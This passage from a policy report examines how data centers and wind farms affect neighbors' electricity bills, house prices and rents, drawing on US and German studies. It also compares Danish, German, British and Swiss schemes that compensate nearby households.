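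Bowring wants data centers to contract for their own power plants, or else to buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. In the example with 100,000 megawatts of existing demand, the price for existing customers would stay at $100, and the data centers would pay whatever was needed to build another 10,000 megawatts. The proposal would also protect households from paying for data centers that never open. Data centers would still compete with everyone else for electricity hour by hour, which would raise its price unless the new plants produced enough to prevent that.

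PJM has proposed an extra auction to cover the capacity shortfall. Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, reports that PJM says the plan's success depends on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts. PJM can decide how much a utility or supplier owes for capacity, but state regulators control much of how that cost is divided between a data center and nearby households.

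### Adding bills to the accounts

House-price studies can't measure the cost of a rate increase shared by homes near a data center and homes farther away, because it cancels out when the two groups are compared. Even if it didn't cancel out, the effect would be hard to detect. At a 5% discount rate, an extra $83 a year forever is worth $1,667, or 0.4% of the price of a $400,000 house. In the New York tests described earlier, even the best regression's estimate of a 5% effect was off by more than 0.4 percentage points.

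Comparing homes on either side of a border between two utilities could reveal a difference in local rates, but it would miss a cost that both utilities pay through PJM. It is better to estimate the change in each household's bill directly and add it to the losses from noise. Adding the two does not count the shared part of the bill change twice, because a ring comparison leaves that part out.

The burden on each household depends on its income as well as its electricity use. Suppose rates rise by 0.83 cents per kWh. A household with an income of $25,000 that uses 7,000 kWh a year pays $58 more, or 0.23% of its income. One with an income of $150,000 that uses 14,000 kWh pays $116 more, or 0.08%. The increase takes three times as large a share of the poorer household's income.

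If the regulator instead raises the fixed monthly charge and collects the same total from these two households, each pays $87.50 a year. The poorer household's burden rises to 0.35% of its income and the richer one's falls to 0.06%. The form of the charge therefore affects who loses, as would the form of any credit a developer later put on bills.

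## What studies of wind farms and industrial sites show

The big AI data centers are too new for anyone to measure their effect on nearby house prices after ten years. Wind farms are old enough, and they are similar in many ways. In both cases, a developer puts noisy machinery in a quiet place, the closest households live with it, and a much wider area shares the tax revenue. Factories and gas wells are a harsher comparison because they also pollute.

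### Homes within a mile of a turbine

*Commercial wind turbines and residential home values* (Brunner, Hoen and colleagues, 2024) studied 428 wind projects in 34 US states, using about 496,000 home sales from 2005 to 2020. It compared homes within one, two and three miles of the nearest turbine with homes three to five miles from the same project, before and after the project was announced. About 20,000 of the sales were within a mile of a turbine, compared with roughly 1,200 in the largest earlier US study.

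After the announcement, homes within a mile sold for about 11% less on average than expected based on the comparison homes. Prices fell by about 15% in the first two years and stayed low until the turbines started running, usually about four years after the announcement. Prices then recovered, and by year nine the gap was about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero.

The effect also faded quickly with distance. Between one and two miles, the average fall was about 3% and not statistically significant. When Brunner and colleagues used quarter-mile bands, they found no significant effect beyond 1.25 miles.

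Brunner and colleagues offer several explanations for the recovery. Neighbors may expect the turbines to be worse than they turn out to be, buyers may want a discount until they know how the project will look and sound, and people who like wind power may move in. The mix of projects could also contribute. The sales data end in 2020, so the year-nine estimate can only come from projects announced by 2011. But the effect did not vary with the height or number of turbines, which makes it less likely that older, smaller projects explain the recovery. The timing is also approximate, because they had announcement dates for only 60% of the projects and assumed a four-year gap between announcement and operation for the rest.

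Because prices recover, who loses depends a great deal on when people buy and sell. Suppose the $400,000 house from the earlier examples is within a mile of a new wind farm. An owner who sells in year two gets $340,000, a loss of $60,000. A neighbor who sells an identical house in year nine loses only $8,000 on the price, but has lived near the turbines for seven more years. Someone who buys in year two and sells in year nine gains $52,000, plus any general rise in house prices.

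Buyers who foresaw that gain would have bid more. At a 5% discount rate, $340,000 is a fair price in year two only if the nuisance costs about $9,400 a year until year nine, which is nearly half of the house's $20,000 annual rent. That seems far too high, so buyers probably expected the loss to last. Early sellers received less for their houses because of that mistake.

All of the average effect comes from counties in metropolitan areas with at least 250,000 people. Prices there fell by 14.9% within a mile and by 4.3% between one and two miles. In other counties, the estimated fall within a mile was 0.7%.

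The estimated effect of wind farms on rural house prices is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of about 9%, so a moderate loss is still possible. The difference between the urban and rural estimates is unlikely to be due to chance, so rural homes probably do lose less. Brunner and colleagues suggest that people on the edge of a city may value the scenery more than people deeper in the countryside.

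### What the rest of the school district gains

A ring comparison can't detect a benefit shared by homes at every distance. To look for one, Hoen, Brunner and Schwegman (*Uplifting winds*) compared US school districts with wind farms to districts in the same county without them. School districts are a good unit for this because most can levy their own property taxes, and a wind farm can be a large part of a small district's tax base.

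Home values across the host districts rose by 2.7% to 2.9% after the turbines started running. Including or excluding the homes closest to the turbines made little difference to the average. The average home in a host district sold for about $116,000, so the gain was worth roughly $3,400.

At the same time, schools' local revenue rose by about $800 per pupil and their total spending by about $700. Only about $200 of the added spending went to day-to-day costs such as teaching, and the average number of pupils per teacher hardly changed.

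The gains were concentrated in districts with more than 20 kilowatts of wind capacity per pupil, where local revenue rose by about $1,700 per pupil and home values by 7%. In the rest, revenue rose by about $110 per pupil, and the 2.3% increase in home values was not statistically significant. Hoen and colleagues found no spillover into neighboring districts.

Some of the local revenue may have replaced revenue from other sources. For each extra kilowatt per pupil, local revenue rose by about $20 but total revenue by only $16. The difference could arise because some states give less aid to richer districts.

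Better-funded schools are a likely reason for the rise in home values, but Hoen and colleagues don't claim that schools are the only reason. Lower tax rates and new jobs could have the same effect. The researchers also tested two false start dates, five and eight years before the turbines began running, and found no gain at either date.

Wind farms, like data centers, can lower home values next to the site while raising them across a wider area. The nearby loss is largest before the wind farm is running and paying taxes, and the district's gain appears after that. The table applies both sets of results to three $400,000 homes, assuming that homes near the turbines share fully in the district's 3% gain.

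| Home | Price two years after the announcement | Price nine years after |
|---|---|---|
| Within a mile, in the host district | $340,000 | $404,000 |
| Within a mile, in another district | $340,000 | $392,000 |
| Elsewhere in the host district | $400,000 | $412,000 |

Owners who stay near the turbines may see a small net gain in home value, though they also live with the noise. Those who sell in year two get nothing from the tax revenue because it hasn't started yet. Across the district, the $12,000 gain goes to whoever owns a home when buyers start paying more for homes because of the schools.

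Tenants get none of that gain, and those within a mile could have to live with the turbines while the schools put upward pressure on their rent. Neither US study measured rents, so the better evidence on tenants comes from Germany.

### Prices and rents in Germany

Germany has about 28,000 wind turbines on land, nearly all within two kilometers of a residential area. *Spin city* (Heim, Liebensteiner and Michelet, 2026) estimates how each additional turbine affected its host municipality between 2008 and 2017. The typical municipality in the data covers 47 square kilometers, the area of a circle with a radius of about 3.9 kilometers.

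Developers may choose places where land is cheap, so Heim and colleagues needed an instrumental variable. They used the government's guaranteed price for wind power, which depended on how windy a location was and changed from year to year. Before 2012, the calmest places didn't qualify for it. These rules affected where turbines were profitable for reasons that had little to do with local house prices.

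| Outcome in the municipality | Effect of one more turbine |
|---|---|
| House prices | −1.9% |
| Apartment rents | −2.1% |
| Building permits for homes | −2.2% |
| Overnight hotel stays | −1.5% |
| Tax capacity | +1.8% |

The house-price result depends heavily on the instrument. An ordinary regression with the same controls gives a fall of only 0.04% per turbine. The main risk is that house prices were growing at different rates in windy and calm regions for reasons unrelated to turbines. When Heim and colleagues allowed each German state to have its own price changes each year, the estimate was 1.6%. Differences between states therefore don't seem to explain the result, though differences within states still could.

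Rents fell by about the same percentage as house prices, which suggests that landlords bear most of the cost. But if we use the ends of both 95% confidence intervals, the percentage fall in rents could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2 times the fall in prices. The comparison is also between apartments and houses, whose residents may not mind turbines equally.

The fall in building permits may reflect municipalities giving land to turbines instead of housing, or builders seeing less profit where prices are falling. Either way, fewer new homes would lower pass-through and leave tenants with more of the nuisance.

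Each new turbine lowered house prices by 5.5% in municipalities that had none in 2007, but had no significant effect in those that already had some. The exact figure is uncertain because the instrument predicted turbine construction only weakly in municipalities without turbines in 2007, although a method designed for weak instruments gave nearly the same answer.

Heuer and Sommer (2025), in *Distance and Intensity Effects of Renewable Energy On Property Prices*, used 4.6 million German house listings to compare asking prices within squares one kilometer wide as turbines appeared nearby. Prices were 1.8% lower when a turbine was one to two kilometers away and 1.9% lower when it was two to three kilometers away. They found no effect beyond three kilometers. They had too few homes within one kilometer of a turbine for a reliable estimate, partly because noise rules keep new turbines from being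 built so close.

They also found that additional turbines lowered prices by less than the first. One turbine within three kilometers lowered prices by 2.0%, five to nine by 3.6%, and ten or more by 4.8%. Multiplying a per-turbine estimate by the number of turbines can therefore greatly overstate the loss. For example, ten turbines at 1.9% each would come to 19%, about four times the 4.8% measured for ten or more.

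Heuer and Sommer report larger falls in places with low incomes and few people, the reverse of the US pattern. Germany and the US differ in what counts as rural, and German homes are rarely far from a town. The German result is still a reason not to assume that a facility in the countryside is harmless.

### What residents would pay to avoid a turbine

House prices alone don't show how much residents mind a turbine. If people leave a neighborhood even though housing there has become cheaper, the savings must be too small to make up for the turbine. *Gone with the Wind* (Quentel 2025) builds on this idea to estimate v, the value that occupants put on the nuisance.

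Quentel first estimated how wind turbines change house prices and population in 133,339 small neighborhoods in Germany. Turbines installed in 2000 averaged 71 meters in height, and those installed in 2017 averaged 127 meters. The added height made some places much better for wind power than before, especially where hills upwind block the wind near the ground. Quentel used that change as an instrument and found that each new turbine within three kilometers lowered house prices by 2.1% and reduced the share of residents with a college education by 0.6 percentage points.

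The second step turns those responses into a change in the quality of life, using a model in which people choose where to live and work:

**change in quality of life = (change in residents / κ) + α × change in house prices − change in wages within reach**

All changes are in percent. α is the share of income spent on housing, about 0.24, and κ, which is 4.56, measures how readily people move to places where they would be better off. If housing prices fall by 2.1% and nobody leaves, quality of life has fallen by the equivalent of about 0.5% of income, because cheaper housing exactly offsets the loss. If some people leave despite the lower prices, quality of life has fallen by more.

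Quentel estimates that residents with a college education would pay 0.9% of their income to avoid one more turbine, and other residents 0.6%. If rents fall by the same 2.1% as house prices, we can split that cost the way earlier sections did:

| Residents | Value of the nuisance (v) | Saved on housing (d) | Implied rent pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| College education | 0.9% of income | 0.48% | 54% |
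| No college education | 0.6% of income | 0.53% | 88% |

For a tenant household without a college education that earns $60,000 a year, the turbine's nuisance amounts to a loss of $360 a year, and lower rent offsets $315 of it. A college-educated household with the same income loses $540 and gets back $290. So the tenants who mind the turbine more also lose more after the rent reduction, unless they move. These splits are rough, and an alternative set of estimates in the same paper puts the nuisance at 1.4% of income for college-educated households and 0.9% for the others, which would lower pass-through to 35% and 58%, respectively.

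Quentel puts the total cost of Germany's turbines to local residents at about $5.6 billion a year, or $67 for each person in the country. That total appears to leave out what owners lose when house prices fall. People in the model live on their wages and pay for housing, but nobody receives the rent. A fall in house prices therefore helps residents in the model without hurting anyone, when in reality it helps tenants at the owners' expense.

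The model also shows that placing turbines where few people live could have produced the same electricity at about a seventh of the cost to residents. But 5% of municipalities would have had 74% of the turbines instead of 57%, and more turbines would have been in poor and rural places. Data center developers face the same tradeoff when they move from suburbs to the countryside, where they harm fewer people but those people tend to have less money.

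### Why the estimates vary so much

Heuer and Sommer cite a meta-analysis by Schütt (2024), which combined the results of many studies and found that wind turbines lowered property values within about two miles by an average of only 0.68%. The studies Quentel reviews found falls of 1.6% to 14%.

| Source | Area | Change in house prices |
|---|---|---|
| Brunner and colleagues | Within 1 mile, US | −11% on average, −15% after two years, about −2% after nine |
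| Hoen and colleagues | Host school district, US | +3% |
| Heim and colleagues | Host municipality, Germany | −1.9% for each turbine |
| Heuer and Sommer | 1 to 3 kilometers, Germany | −1.8% to −1.9% |
| Quentel | Within 3 kilometers, Germany | −2.1% for each turbine |
| Schütt | Within about 2 miles, average of many studies | −0.68% |

Distance explains some of the variation. If homes are evenly spaced, a quarter of those within two miles are within one mile. Brunner and colleagues' estimates then imply an average loss of about 5% within two miles, which is less than half the loss within one mile but still several times Schütt's average.

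Timing accounts for more of the difference. Heuer and Sommer separate out the four years before a turbine goes up, when losses in the United States were largest, so their results mostly describe homes near finished turbines. Their estimate of 1.9% is close to the 2% loss that remained after nine years in the United States. Averaging over many years of operation produces a small effect even if people who sold early lost a lot.

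Older American studies also had few home sales near turbines to analyze, so the many that found no significant effect could easily have missed one of several percent. Schütt's average is a fair guide to the typical home within two miles of a typical wind farm, but a poor one to what happens to a homeowner half a mile away who has to sell before construction ends.

### Toxic plants and gas wells

Heuer and Sommer's estimates for wind turbines are, as they say, small compared with the effects of industrial plants, but the early American losses are about as large as those near polluting factories. Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015), in *Environmental Health Risks and Housing Values*, studied about 1,600 openings and closings of US plants that release toxic chemicals. Home values within half a mile fell by about 11% after a plant opened. The pollution was detectable only within about a mile.

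Home values barely recovered when the plants closed, so owners who lost money when a plant opened can't count on getting it back when it shuts. Buyers may have worried about contaminated soil, or expected another factory to take over the site. A closure also removes jobs, so local incomes fall just as the air gets cleaner.

Data centers don't leave toxic waste on the scale of a chemical plant, so there is less reason to expect a lasting loss in nearby home values. But an abandoned data center would still leave a huge windowless building, a substation and transmission lines. If the site stays industrial, buyers have little reason to pay as much for a home nearby as they would have when the site was a field.

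A gas well can affect homes at the same distance from it very differently. In *The Housing Market Impacts of Shale Gas Development* (2015), Muehlenbachs, Spiller and Timmins studied home sales in Pennsylvania. Homes that relied on groundwater lost substantial value when gas companies drilled nearby. Homes with piped water gained a little, probably because gas companies pay landowners for the right to drill.

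An average over all of these homes could hide both effects. Near a data center, the equivalent groups might be homes facing the cooling fans and homes behind a hill, or owners with land a developer wants and owners without such land.

### What carries over to data centers

Data center noise is similar in level to wind turbine noise but steadier. Quentel reports that a turbine produces about 45 decibels at 500 meters. The data center in the earlier example, which produces 60 dBA at 500 feet, would be at about 50 dBA at that distance. Turbines get quieter when the wind drops, but a data center also runs on calm nights, when there is little other sound to cover it. Wind studies may therefore understate the harm from a data center's hum at the same average level.

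The view matters less for data centers than for wind farms. Turbines stand well above the trees, and dozens can be visible from a house miles away. Most data centers are low enough for trees or an earth bank to hide them from all but the nearest homes. Heuer and Sommer cite a Danish study that measured the effects of sight and noise separately. It found that seeing turbines lowered house prices by up to 3%, while hearing them lowered prices by 3% to 7%.

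The evidence so far suggests that losses extend farther from data centers than from wind farms, even though data centers have a smaller visual effect. Schlauch and Greenhill found losses out to three miles from large data centers, while the effect of wind farms disappeared after 1.25 miles. Traffic, power lines and possible expansion may explain the difference, but wind studies can't be used to estimate the losses they cause.

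The most important open question is whether prices near data centers will recover. Prices near wind farms had only begun to recover after five years, so the five years of losses that Schlauch and Greenhill found near data centers don't rule out a similar recovery.

The recovery will probably be weaker near data centers, for two reasons. Neighbors of a finished wind farm know how it affects them, but a data center campus can keep adding buildings for seven years or more, and each phase brings back the construction noise and uncertainty. The equipment can also get louder if the operator installs hotter computers that need more cooling.

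Better information might shrink the early losses. Brunner and colleagues point out that residents rarely see a simulation of the view from their own homes and never hear a simulation of the sound. A data center developer could provide both before a project is approved. Sound models have errors of several decibels, but a buyer would still learn more from a rough forecast for a particular house than from rumor.

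The first facility in an area seems to have a larger effect than later ones for data centers as well as turbines. Both German studies of additional turbines found this pattern, and Schlauch and Greenhill found larger losses around the first large data center in an area. Grouping data centers together would therefore reduce the total loss, but it would also put all of them in the same few neighborhoods, as Quentel's low-cost plan does with turbines.

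Wind developers and data center companies pay different groups of people for land. A wind developer typically leases small plots from many farmers, who keep working around the turbines and collect rent for decades, so some of the people who hear the turbines are also paid for them. Data center companies generally buy their sites outright. The seller may then move away, and the neighbors get nothing from the sale. Annual payments to neighbors would have to come from a separate program.

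A data center can add far more to the tax base than a wind farm, but the benefit depends on how many people share it. The typical host district in the wind study had about 500 pupils. The same revenue in a suburban district with 50,000 pupils would provide a hundredth as much per pupil. Tax exemptions and cuts in state aid can reduce the benefit further. If the county collects the tax instead of the school district, the money may go to roads or a general tax cut.

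Neither wind farms nor data centers employ many people once they are built, but they seem to affect local construction differently. Building permits fell in German municipalities that got turbines, while Yue and Zeng found that permits rose in American counties that got data centers. Rents can therefore move in opposite directions, at least for a few years. They are slightly lower near new German turbines, but they jumped in Abilene as construction workers arrived.

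Wind farms and data centers also have opposite effects on the power grid, since wind farms supply electricity and data centers use it. Quentel estimates that Germany's planned expansion of wind power on land would bring about $42 billion in benefits from cheaper electricity, at least five times the estimated cost to nearby residents. Both kinds of site can expose neighbors to noise, but wind farms help hold down power prices, while data centers may raise their neighbors' bills.

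## Benefit-sharing schemes in use and whom they pay

Several European countries have programs that pay people who live near wind turbines, solar parks or power lines. Some of the money goes to the owners of homes, some to the people living in them and some to the municipality. The landlord and tenant of the same home can therefore get very different amounts.

### Denmark pays owners and residents separately

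Denmark has four schemes for the neighbors of new wind and solar projects, and the developer pays for all of them. The current terms are in *Informationsmøde om nye vindmøller og solceller*, the Danish Energy Agency's template for the letter neighbors receive before a project goes ahead.

Under the oldest scheme, the developer of a wind or solar project pays homeowners for their loss if the project lowers their home's value by more than 1%. Owners can claim for free if the home is within six times the turbine's height (900 meters for a 150-meter turbine) or within 200 meters of a solar panel. Owners farther away pay a fee of 4,000 kroner (about $600), which is refunded if their claim succeeds.

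Danish homeowners have to file a claim for lost home value within eight weeks of a public meeting held while the wind project is still being planned. A public valuation authority inspects the home only after the developer has built the project, which can be years later. If home prices recover once the turbines are running, as they mostly did near American wind farms, an owner who stays will collect money for a loss that later shrinks.

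The second scheme lets owners within the same distance require the developer to buy their home if the authority finds a loss of more than 1%. The owner normally has a year from the start of production to decide, and the developer deducts any compensation it has already paid. The option helps owners who mind a turbine much more than buyers do, because compensation based on the market price would not cover their loss.

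Residents get a yearly payment instead, called the VE-bonus. It goes to households within eight times the turbine's height or 200 meters of a solar panel, whether they own or rent, and it is tax-free. Each household receives the market value of the electricity from a small slice of the project:

**bonus = (9.75 kW / project's capacity in kW) × electricity produced × market price**

In Energistyrelsen's example, a 65-megawatt wind farm produces 233 million kWh a year and sells it at 0.46 kroner per kWh. Each household's 0.015% share comes to about 16,000 kroner (roughly $2,400) a year. Neighbors of solar parks can expect about 4,500 kroner.

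Households together can't receive more than 1.5% of a project's capacity, which keeps projects near towns affordable for developers. A 50-megawatt wind farm reaches that limit at about 76 households. With 200 households nearby, each one's share falls from 9.75 kW to 3.75 kW, which would cut a 16,000-kroner bonus to about 6,200 kroner.

The bonus lasts as long as the project operates, and a resident who moves out loses it to whoever moves in. Energistyrelsen's *Notat om VE-bonusordning* (2019), the memo that proposed the scheme, also recommended that the payment not reduce anyone's public benefits. Otherwise a single parent might have to turn it down to keep a free childcare place.

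The bonus replaced a rule that made developers offer local people shares in a wind farm. A share cost about 2,800 kroner and returned about 300 a year. Only about 5% of the eligible people living within four to eight turbine heights bought any, and most shares went to people who lived far from the turbines. A household needed savings to benefit, so the rule did least for neighbors with little money.

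Under the fourth scheme, the green pool, developers make a one-time payment to the municipality, now 313,000 kroner per megawatt of wind power and 125,000 per megawatt of solar. The developer of the 65-megawatt wind farm would pay about 20 million kroner ($3 million). Residents and local groups then apply to the municipality for grants.

### What Danish neighbors have received

Energistyrelsen's *Dataopgørelse over VE-ordningerne 2020-2025* (2026) counts payments from 56 projects, of which 49 are solar parks.

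| Scheme | Take-up | Average amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost property value | Authority assessed about 30% of the 550 homes that could claim for free | Just under 100,000 kroner, or 8% of the home's value, for successful claims |
| Option to sell | Owners used 18 of 64 options | About 1.9 million kroner per home |
| Yearly bonus, wind | 51% of nearby homes in 2024 | About 7,000 kroner |
| Yearly bonus, solar | 40% of nearby homes in 2024 | About 2,600 kroner |

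The 8% figure overstates the loss on a typical nearby home, because it covers only owners who claimed and won. The authority rejected a third of all claims. Within the free-claim zone, 99 of the 550 homes received an award, averaging 9%. If the rest lost nothing, the average loss across the zone was about 1.6%. The true average is probably higher, since some owners settled privately with the developer and others may have missed the deadline.

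Distance limits would have excluded many successful claimants. Of the 196 successful claims, 97 came from homes outside the free-claim zone, the farthest about 2.2 kilometers from a turbine.

In its 2019 memo, the government predicted that almost every eligible home would take the bonus, since joining is free, but it has reached far fewer people than expected. Some of the other homes are empty or belong to people involved in the project, but other households never asked for the money. Energistyrelsen's *Evaluering af VE-ordningerne* (2026) points out that the law requires developers to tell neighbors about the bonus only around the public meeting, not when the project starts running. A tenant who moves in a year later may therefore never hear of it.

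For households that claim it, the bonus can be worth more than the compensation owners receive for lost property value. Wind farms that ran for all of 2024 paid about 7,300 kroner per household that year, under an older formula with a smaller share. Using the 2019 memo's assumptions of 20 years and a 5% discount rate, annual payments of that size are worth about 91,000 kroner today. Successful claims for lost property value near wind farms averaged roughly 67,000 kroner.

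An owner-occupier can collect both the compensation and the bonus. In a rented home, the landlord gets the compensation and the tenants get the bonus, at least at first. Because the bonus comes with the address, new tenants may be willing to pay more rent, which would pass some of the bonus to the landlord.

Residents and local groups asked for about two and a half times as much money from the green pool as municipalities had handed out. Around 36% of the money handed out went to buildings and facilities such as village halls, and 80% stayed within five kilometers of the project.

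### Germany pays the municipality

Germany's main scheme sends money to local governments instead of households. Operators of wind farms and solar parks may pay nearby municipalities up to 0.2 cents for each kilowatt-hour they produce. Fachagentur Wind- und Solarenergie's *§ 6 EEG 2023 in der Umsetzung* (2024) reports that the rule has applied to new projects since 2021 and to existing wind farms since 2023. Wind farm payments go to municipalities within 2.5 kilometers, according to LEKA MV (2024), a state energy agency.

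The Danish example wind farm could pay €466,000 a year under this rule. Over 20 years, discounted at 5%, those payments are worth about €5.8 million today, roughly twice what the same farm would put into the Danish green pool. But German households near the turbines have no right to any of the money. They benefit only if the municipality spends it on something they use or lowers a tax they pay.

Payment is voluntary under German federal law. Operators that receive subsidies can reclaim the money from the grid operator, as the Bundestag's research service explains, so paying costs them little. The Kommunale Spitzenverbände, which represent towns and counties, still objected that a voluntary payment gives municipalities no reliable income.

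The wind industry's association, BWE (2022), disagreed, arguing that its members were already offering the payments widely and that a mandatory rule might be unconstitutional. A month later, the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld a mandatory scheme in the state of Mecklenburg-Vorpommern. Stiftung Umweltenergierecht (2025), a foundation that studies energy law, says the ruling settled the constitutional question as long as federal law leaves the states room to act.

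Some state laws also allow payments to individuals. In Saxony, an operator can agree with the municipality to offer residents cheaper electricity or a yearly cash payment, according to the text on REVOSax, the state's legal database. Tenants would qualify as residents, but a landlord who lives elsewhere would not.

### British bill discounts and Swiss noise compensation

Britain plans to give households near new power lines a discount on their electricity bills. Those within 500 meters of new or significantly upgraded transmission equipment will get up to £250 a year for up to 10 years, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Scheme design for bill discounts for transmission network infrastructure*. At a 5% discount rate, the full £2,500 is worth about £1,930 today, or 0.8% of the price of a £250,000 home.

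All electricity customers will pay for the discounts through a levy, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Electricity Transmission Network Bill Discount Scheme Secondary Legislation* (2026). In Denmark, the developer pays instead. The British approach makes more sense for a power line that serves the whole country than for a data center that serves one company.

Most households won't have to apply. Suppliers will take the money off bills every six months, according to MoneyWeek's *Thousands of households near pylons to get £250 a year*, though homes on commercial meters may have to ask for it. Automatic payment avoids the problem that left half of the Danish bonuses unclaimed. Tenants who pay their own bills will also get the discount directly. If the landlord pays, the discount may go to the landlord unless the rules require them to pass it on.

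Nobody has received a discount yet, so there is no evidence on how well the scheme works. Ofgem, the energy regulator that will run it, expects the first payments in early 2027. The government also plans community funds alongside the discounts, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Bill discount scheme* (2026). These funds normally pay for shared projects, so whether a neighbor benefits depends on which projects they support.

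Switzerland's rules for road and railway noise favor property owners. Fahrländer and colleagues explained in 2015 that cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, and railway companies would have to compensate owners for losses from excessive noise. At the time, only owners near Zurich airport were receiving such payments. Because just 40% of Swiss households own their home, most of the people who hear the noise would get nothing.

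Swiss law slows changes in sitting tenants' rents, so a landlord could collect compensation for a loss that the tenant is still bearing. Paying the landlord would be fair if lower rents already compensated the tenant.

Some owners would also receive no compensation for their losses, because payments start only when average noise exceeds a legal limit. The limit varies with the noise source, the time of day and the type of area. Fahrländer and colleagues found that noise below these limits also reduces rents and property values.

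The table shows who would receive money from each scheme.

| Scheme | Who pays | Renter | Owner-occupier | Absent landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, lost property value | Developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, option to sell | Developer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, yearly bonus | Developer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Denmark, former share purchase | Residents invest | If they bought shares | If they bought shares | Not without living nearby |
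| Denmark, green pool | Developer | Through local projects | Through local projects | Only if property values rise |
| Germany, payment per kWh | Operator, often reimbursed | Through local services | Through local services and property values | Only if property values rise |
| Britain, bill discount | All electricity customers | Yes, if they pay the bill | Yes | Only if they pay the bill |
| Switzerland, noise compensation | Canton or railway company | No | Yes | Yes |

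### Taxes and negotiated deals for data centers

American communities mostly rely on taxes and on bargaining with each data center developer. The American Planning Association's August 2026 article *Data Centers and the Future of Economic Development* describes local efforts so far as mostly reactive. One-off negotiations can win benefits for a community, but the result depends on how well the local government bargains.

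Those negotiations can produce several kinds of payment, including community benefit agreements. In these contracts, the developer promises things such as money for a local fund, limits on noise or jobs for residents. Renters gain if they can use what the agreement pays for, while landlords who live elsewhere gain only if the improvements raise rents or property values.

A property-value guarantee typically covers the difference if a home sells for less than an appraiser estimates it would have sold for without the project. If the $400,000 house from the earlier examples sold for $371,200, the developer would pay the owner $28,800. The guarantee would pay owners only when they sell and would pay tenants nothing. A property tax rebate also goes to owners first, including landlords who live elsewhere, and tenants benefit only if it holds down their rent.

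Some states exempt data centers from part of their property tax, which takes revenue from local governments and can leave less to share. The American Planning Association says large data centers seldom meet the usual test for a subsidy, which is that the project wouldn't have come without it. But if a town refuses to offer one, the developer may build just across the border, and the town would get the noise but none of the revenue.

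A local fund can look more generous than it is when the developer also gets a tax exemption. Suppose a data center would normally owe $20 million a year in property tax, and the state exempts 60% of it. The developer then pays $8 million in tax and puts $1 million a year into a fund for neighbors. If the developer would have built there without the exemption, the community loses $12 million a year in tax and gets $1 million back through the fund, a net loss of $11 million. If it would not have built there otherwise, the community gains the full $9 million.

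Virginia's exemption works differently because it covers sales tax, so local governments there still collect property tax from data centers.

The companies' national promises pay neighbors even less directly. The Ratepayer Protection Pledge covers only electricity costs, so it does not compensate the nearest residents for noise or lost property value. President Trump's call in October for a community "dividend" was closer to the European schemes, but POLITICO's report describes it as an appeal to developers rather than a program with a formula.

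### Payments barely change neighbors' minds

The best evidence on whether payments win support is a Danish survey experiment in Rambøll's *Evaluering af Vedvarende Energiordninger 2025* (2025). The consulting firm asked more than 5,000 people to imagine a wind turbine or large solar park near their home. It randomly told some that they could use one or all of the four schemes. Others heard nothing about the schemes or were told they couldn't use them. Everyone then rated their support from 0 to 10.

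Among people who already lived near a wind or solar project, the schemes made no statistically significant difference to support, which averaged 5.1 without them and between 4.8 and 5.5 with them. The survey didn't include people who had used the option to sell and moved away, so it may have missed some of those who minded the projects most.

The schemes had slightly more effect on people who lived in areas where a developer could build but hadn't yet. The option to sell raised support from 4.6 to 5.1, and the yearly bonus raised it to 4.9. The evidence for the bonus is weak, since one of five comparisons could easily be that significant by chance. Offering all four schemes together raised support only to 4.7, which also makes the larger effect of the option to sell harder to trust.

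The experiment is also limited as evidence about data centers because Rambøll told people they would be able to see the project but not hear it. Payments might matter more, or less, to people who expect a constant hum.

Rambøll also asked neighbors whether the schemes made up for the drawbacks of living near a project, and they said only to a low or moderate degree. They rated the option to sell and the compensation for lost value highest, though the differences were small. Only about 12% of the neighbors were renters, so these ratings mostly reflect owners' views.

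Local politicians saw more value in the schemes. Rambøll interviewed the heads of 10 municipal committees, and several called the schemes a safety net that helped them plan projects and talk with residents. The politicians found the green pool most relevant to those conversations. But the schemes didn't change how much wind and solar power the municipalities wanted, partly because the politicians still heard far more opposition than support.

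A neighbor who is fully compensated for a loss can still oppose the project, for example because they object to how the government chose the site. Low support after a payment therefore doesn't show that the payment was unfair.

### The complaint that payments are bribes

A developer that gives money to a local government may need that government's approval to build, so opponents can see the payment as buying a permit. In Germany, the payment could also be a crime, because the criminal code forbids officials from accepting certain benefits connected with their duties.

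German lawmakers addressed the bribery risk by writing an exception into the law on payments to municipalities. The operator must agree to the payment in writing and get nothing in return. An operator that follows these rules doesn't commit bribery, according to BWE's *Die finanzielle Beteiligung von Gemeinden beim Ausbau der Windenergie an Land* (2023). LEKA MV warns that paying more than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour can still bring a risk of prosecution, especially for solar parks.

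The exception addresses the legal complaint better than the moral one. The government's stated aim is to increase local acceptance, according to a presentation by Eling-Saalmann (2023) of Saxony-Anhalt's energy agency. A critic can therefore fairly reply that the payment is made in the hope of getting something in return.

The Danish schemes have a stronger defense against the charge of bribery because they pay neighbors for a loss or for living nearby, not for supporting the project. A neighbor who opposed the project gets the same bonus as one who welcomed it. The law also sets the formula in advance, so neither side can offer a larger payment for a favorable decision. The payments barely changed neighbors' opinions, so they would have been ineffective as bribes.

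They may have more influence on politicians. Rambøll's earlier 2022 study suggested that the previous Danish schemes had some effect on local politicians' views and decisions about projects. This would support the complaint if the money swayed them, but not if they were more willing to approve a project because they knew its neighbors would get compensation.

When a county negotiates payments with a data center developer while deciding on its permit, the developer can raise its offer to win votes, and the county can spend the money on people who live far from the site. Residents who would hear the hum then have good reason to complain that others agreed to the noise in exchange for money.

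## Designing payments for a data center's neighbors

A county that sets its payment formula before it considers a permit leaves less room for that kind of bargaining. The formula has to specify what the payments are for, which homes and dates they cover, who receives them and in what form. The county can correct the amounts later, as data on noise, rents and sale prices come in.

### What the payments are for

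One aim is to leave each neighbor as well off as before the data center was built. The best argument for this standard is that the neighbors never agreed to the noise, and nobody should have to lose home value to subsidize a company's project. Full compensation also gives the developer a reason to limit the damage, since it will spend $5 million on quieter fans if that saves $7 million in compensation.

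The drawback of full compensation is that it pays richer people more, because it is based on what each household would pay for quiet. Quentel calculates transfers that would fully compensate the neighbors of German wind turbines, funded by a tax on residents everywhere. Before that tax, a college-educated household earning $150,000 would get about $1,360 a year for one turbine, while a household without a college education earning $25,000 would get about $150.

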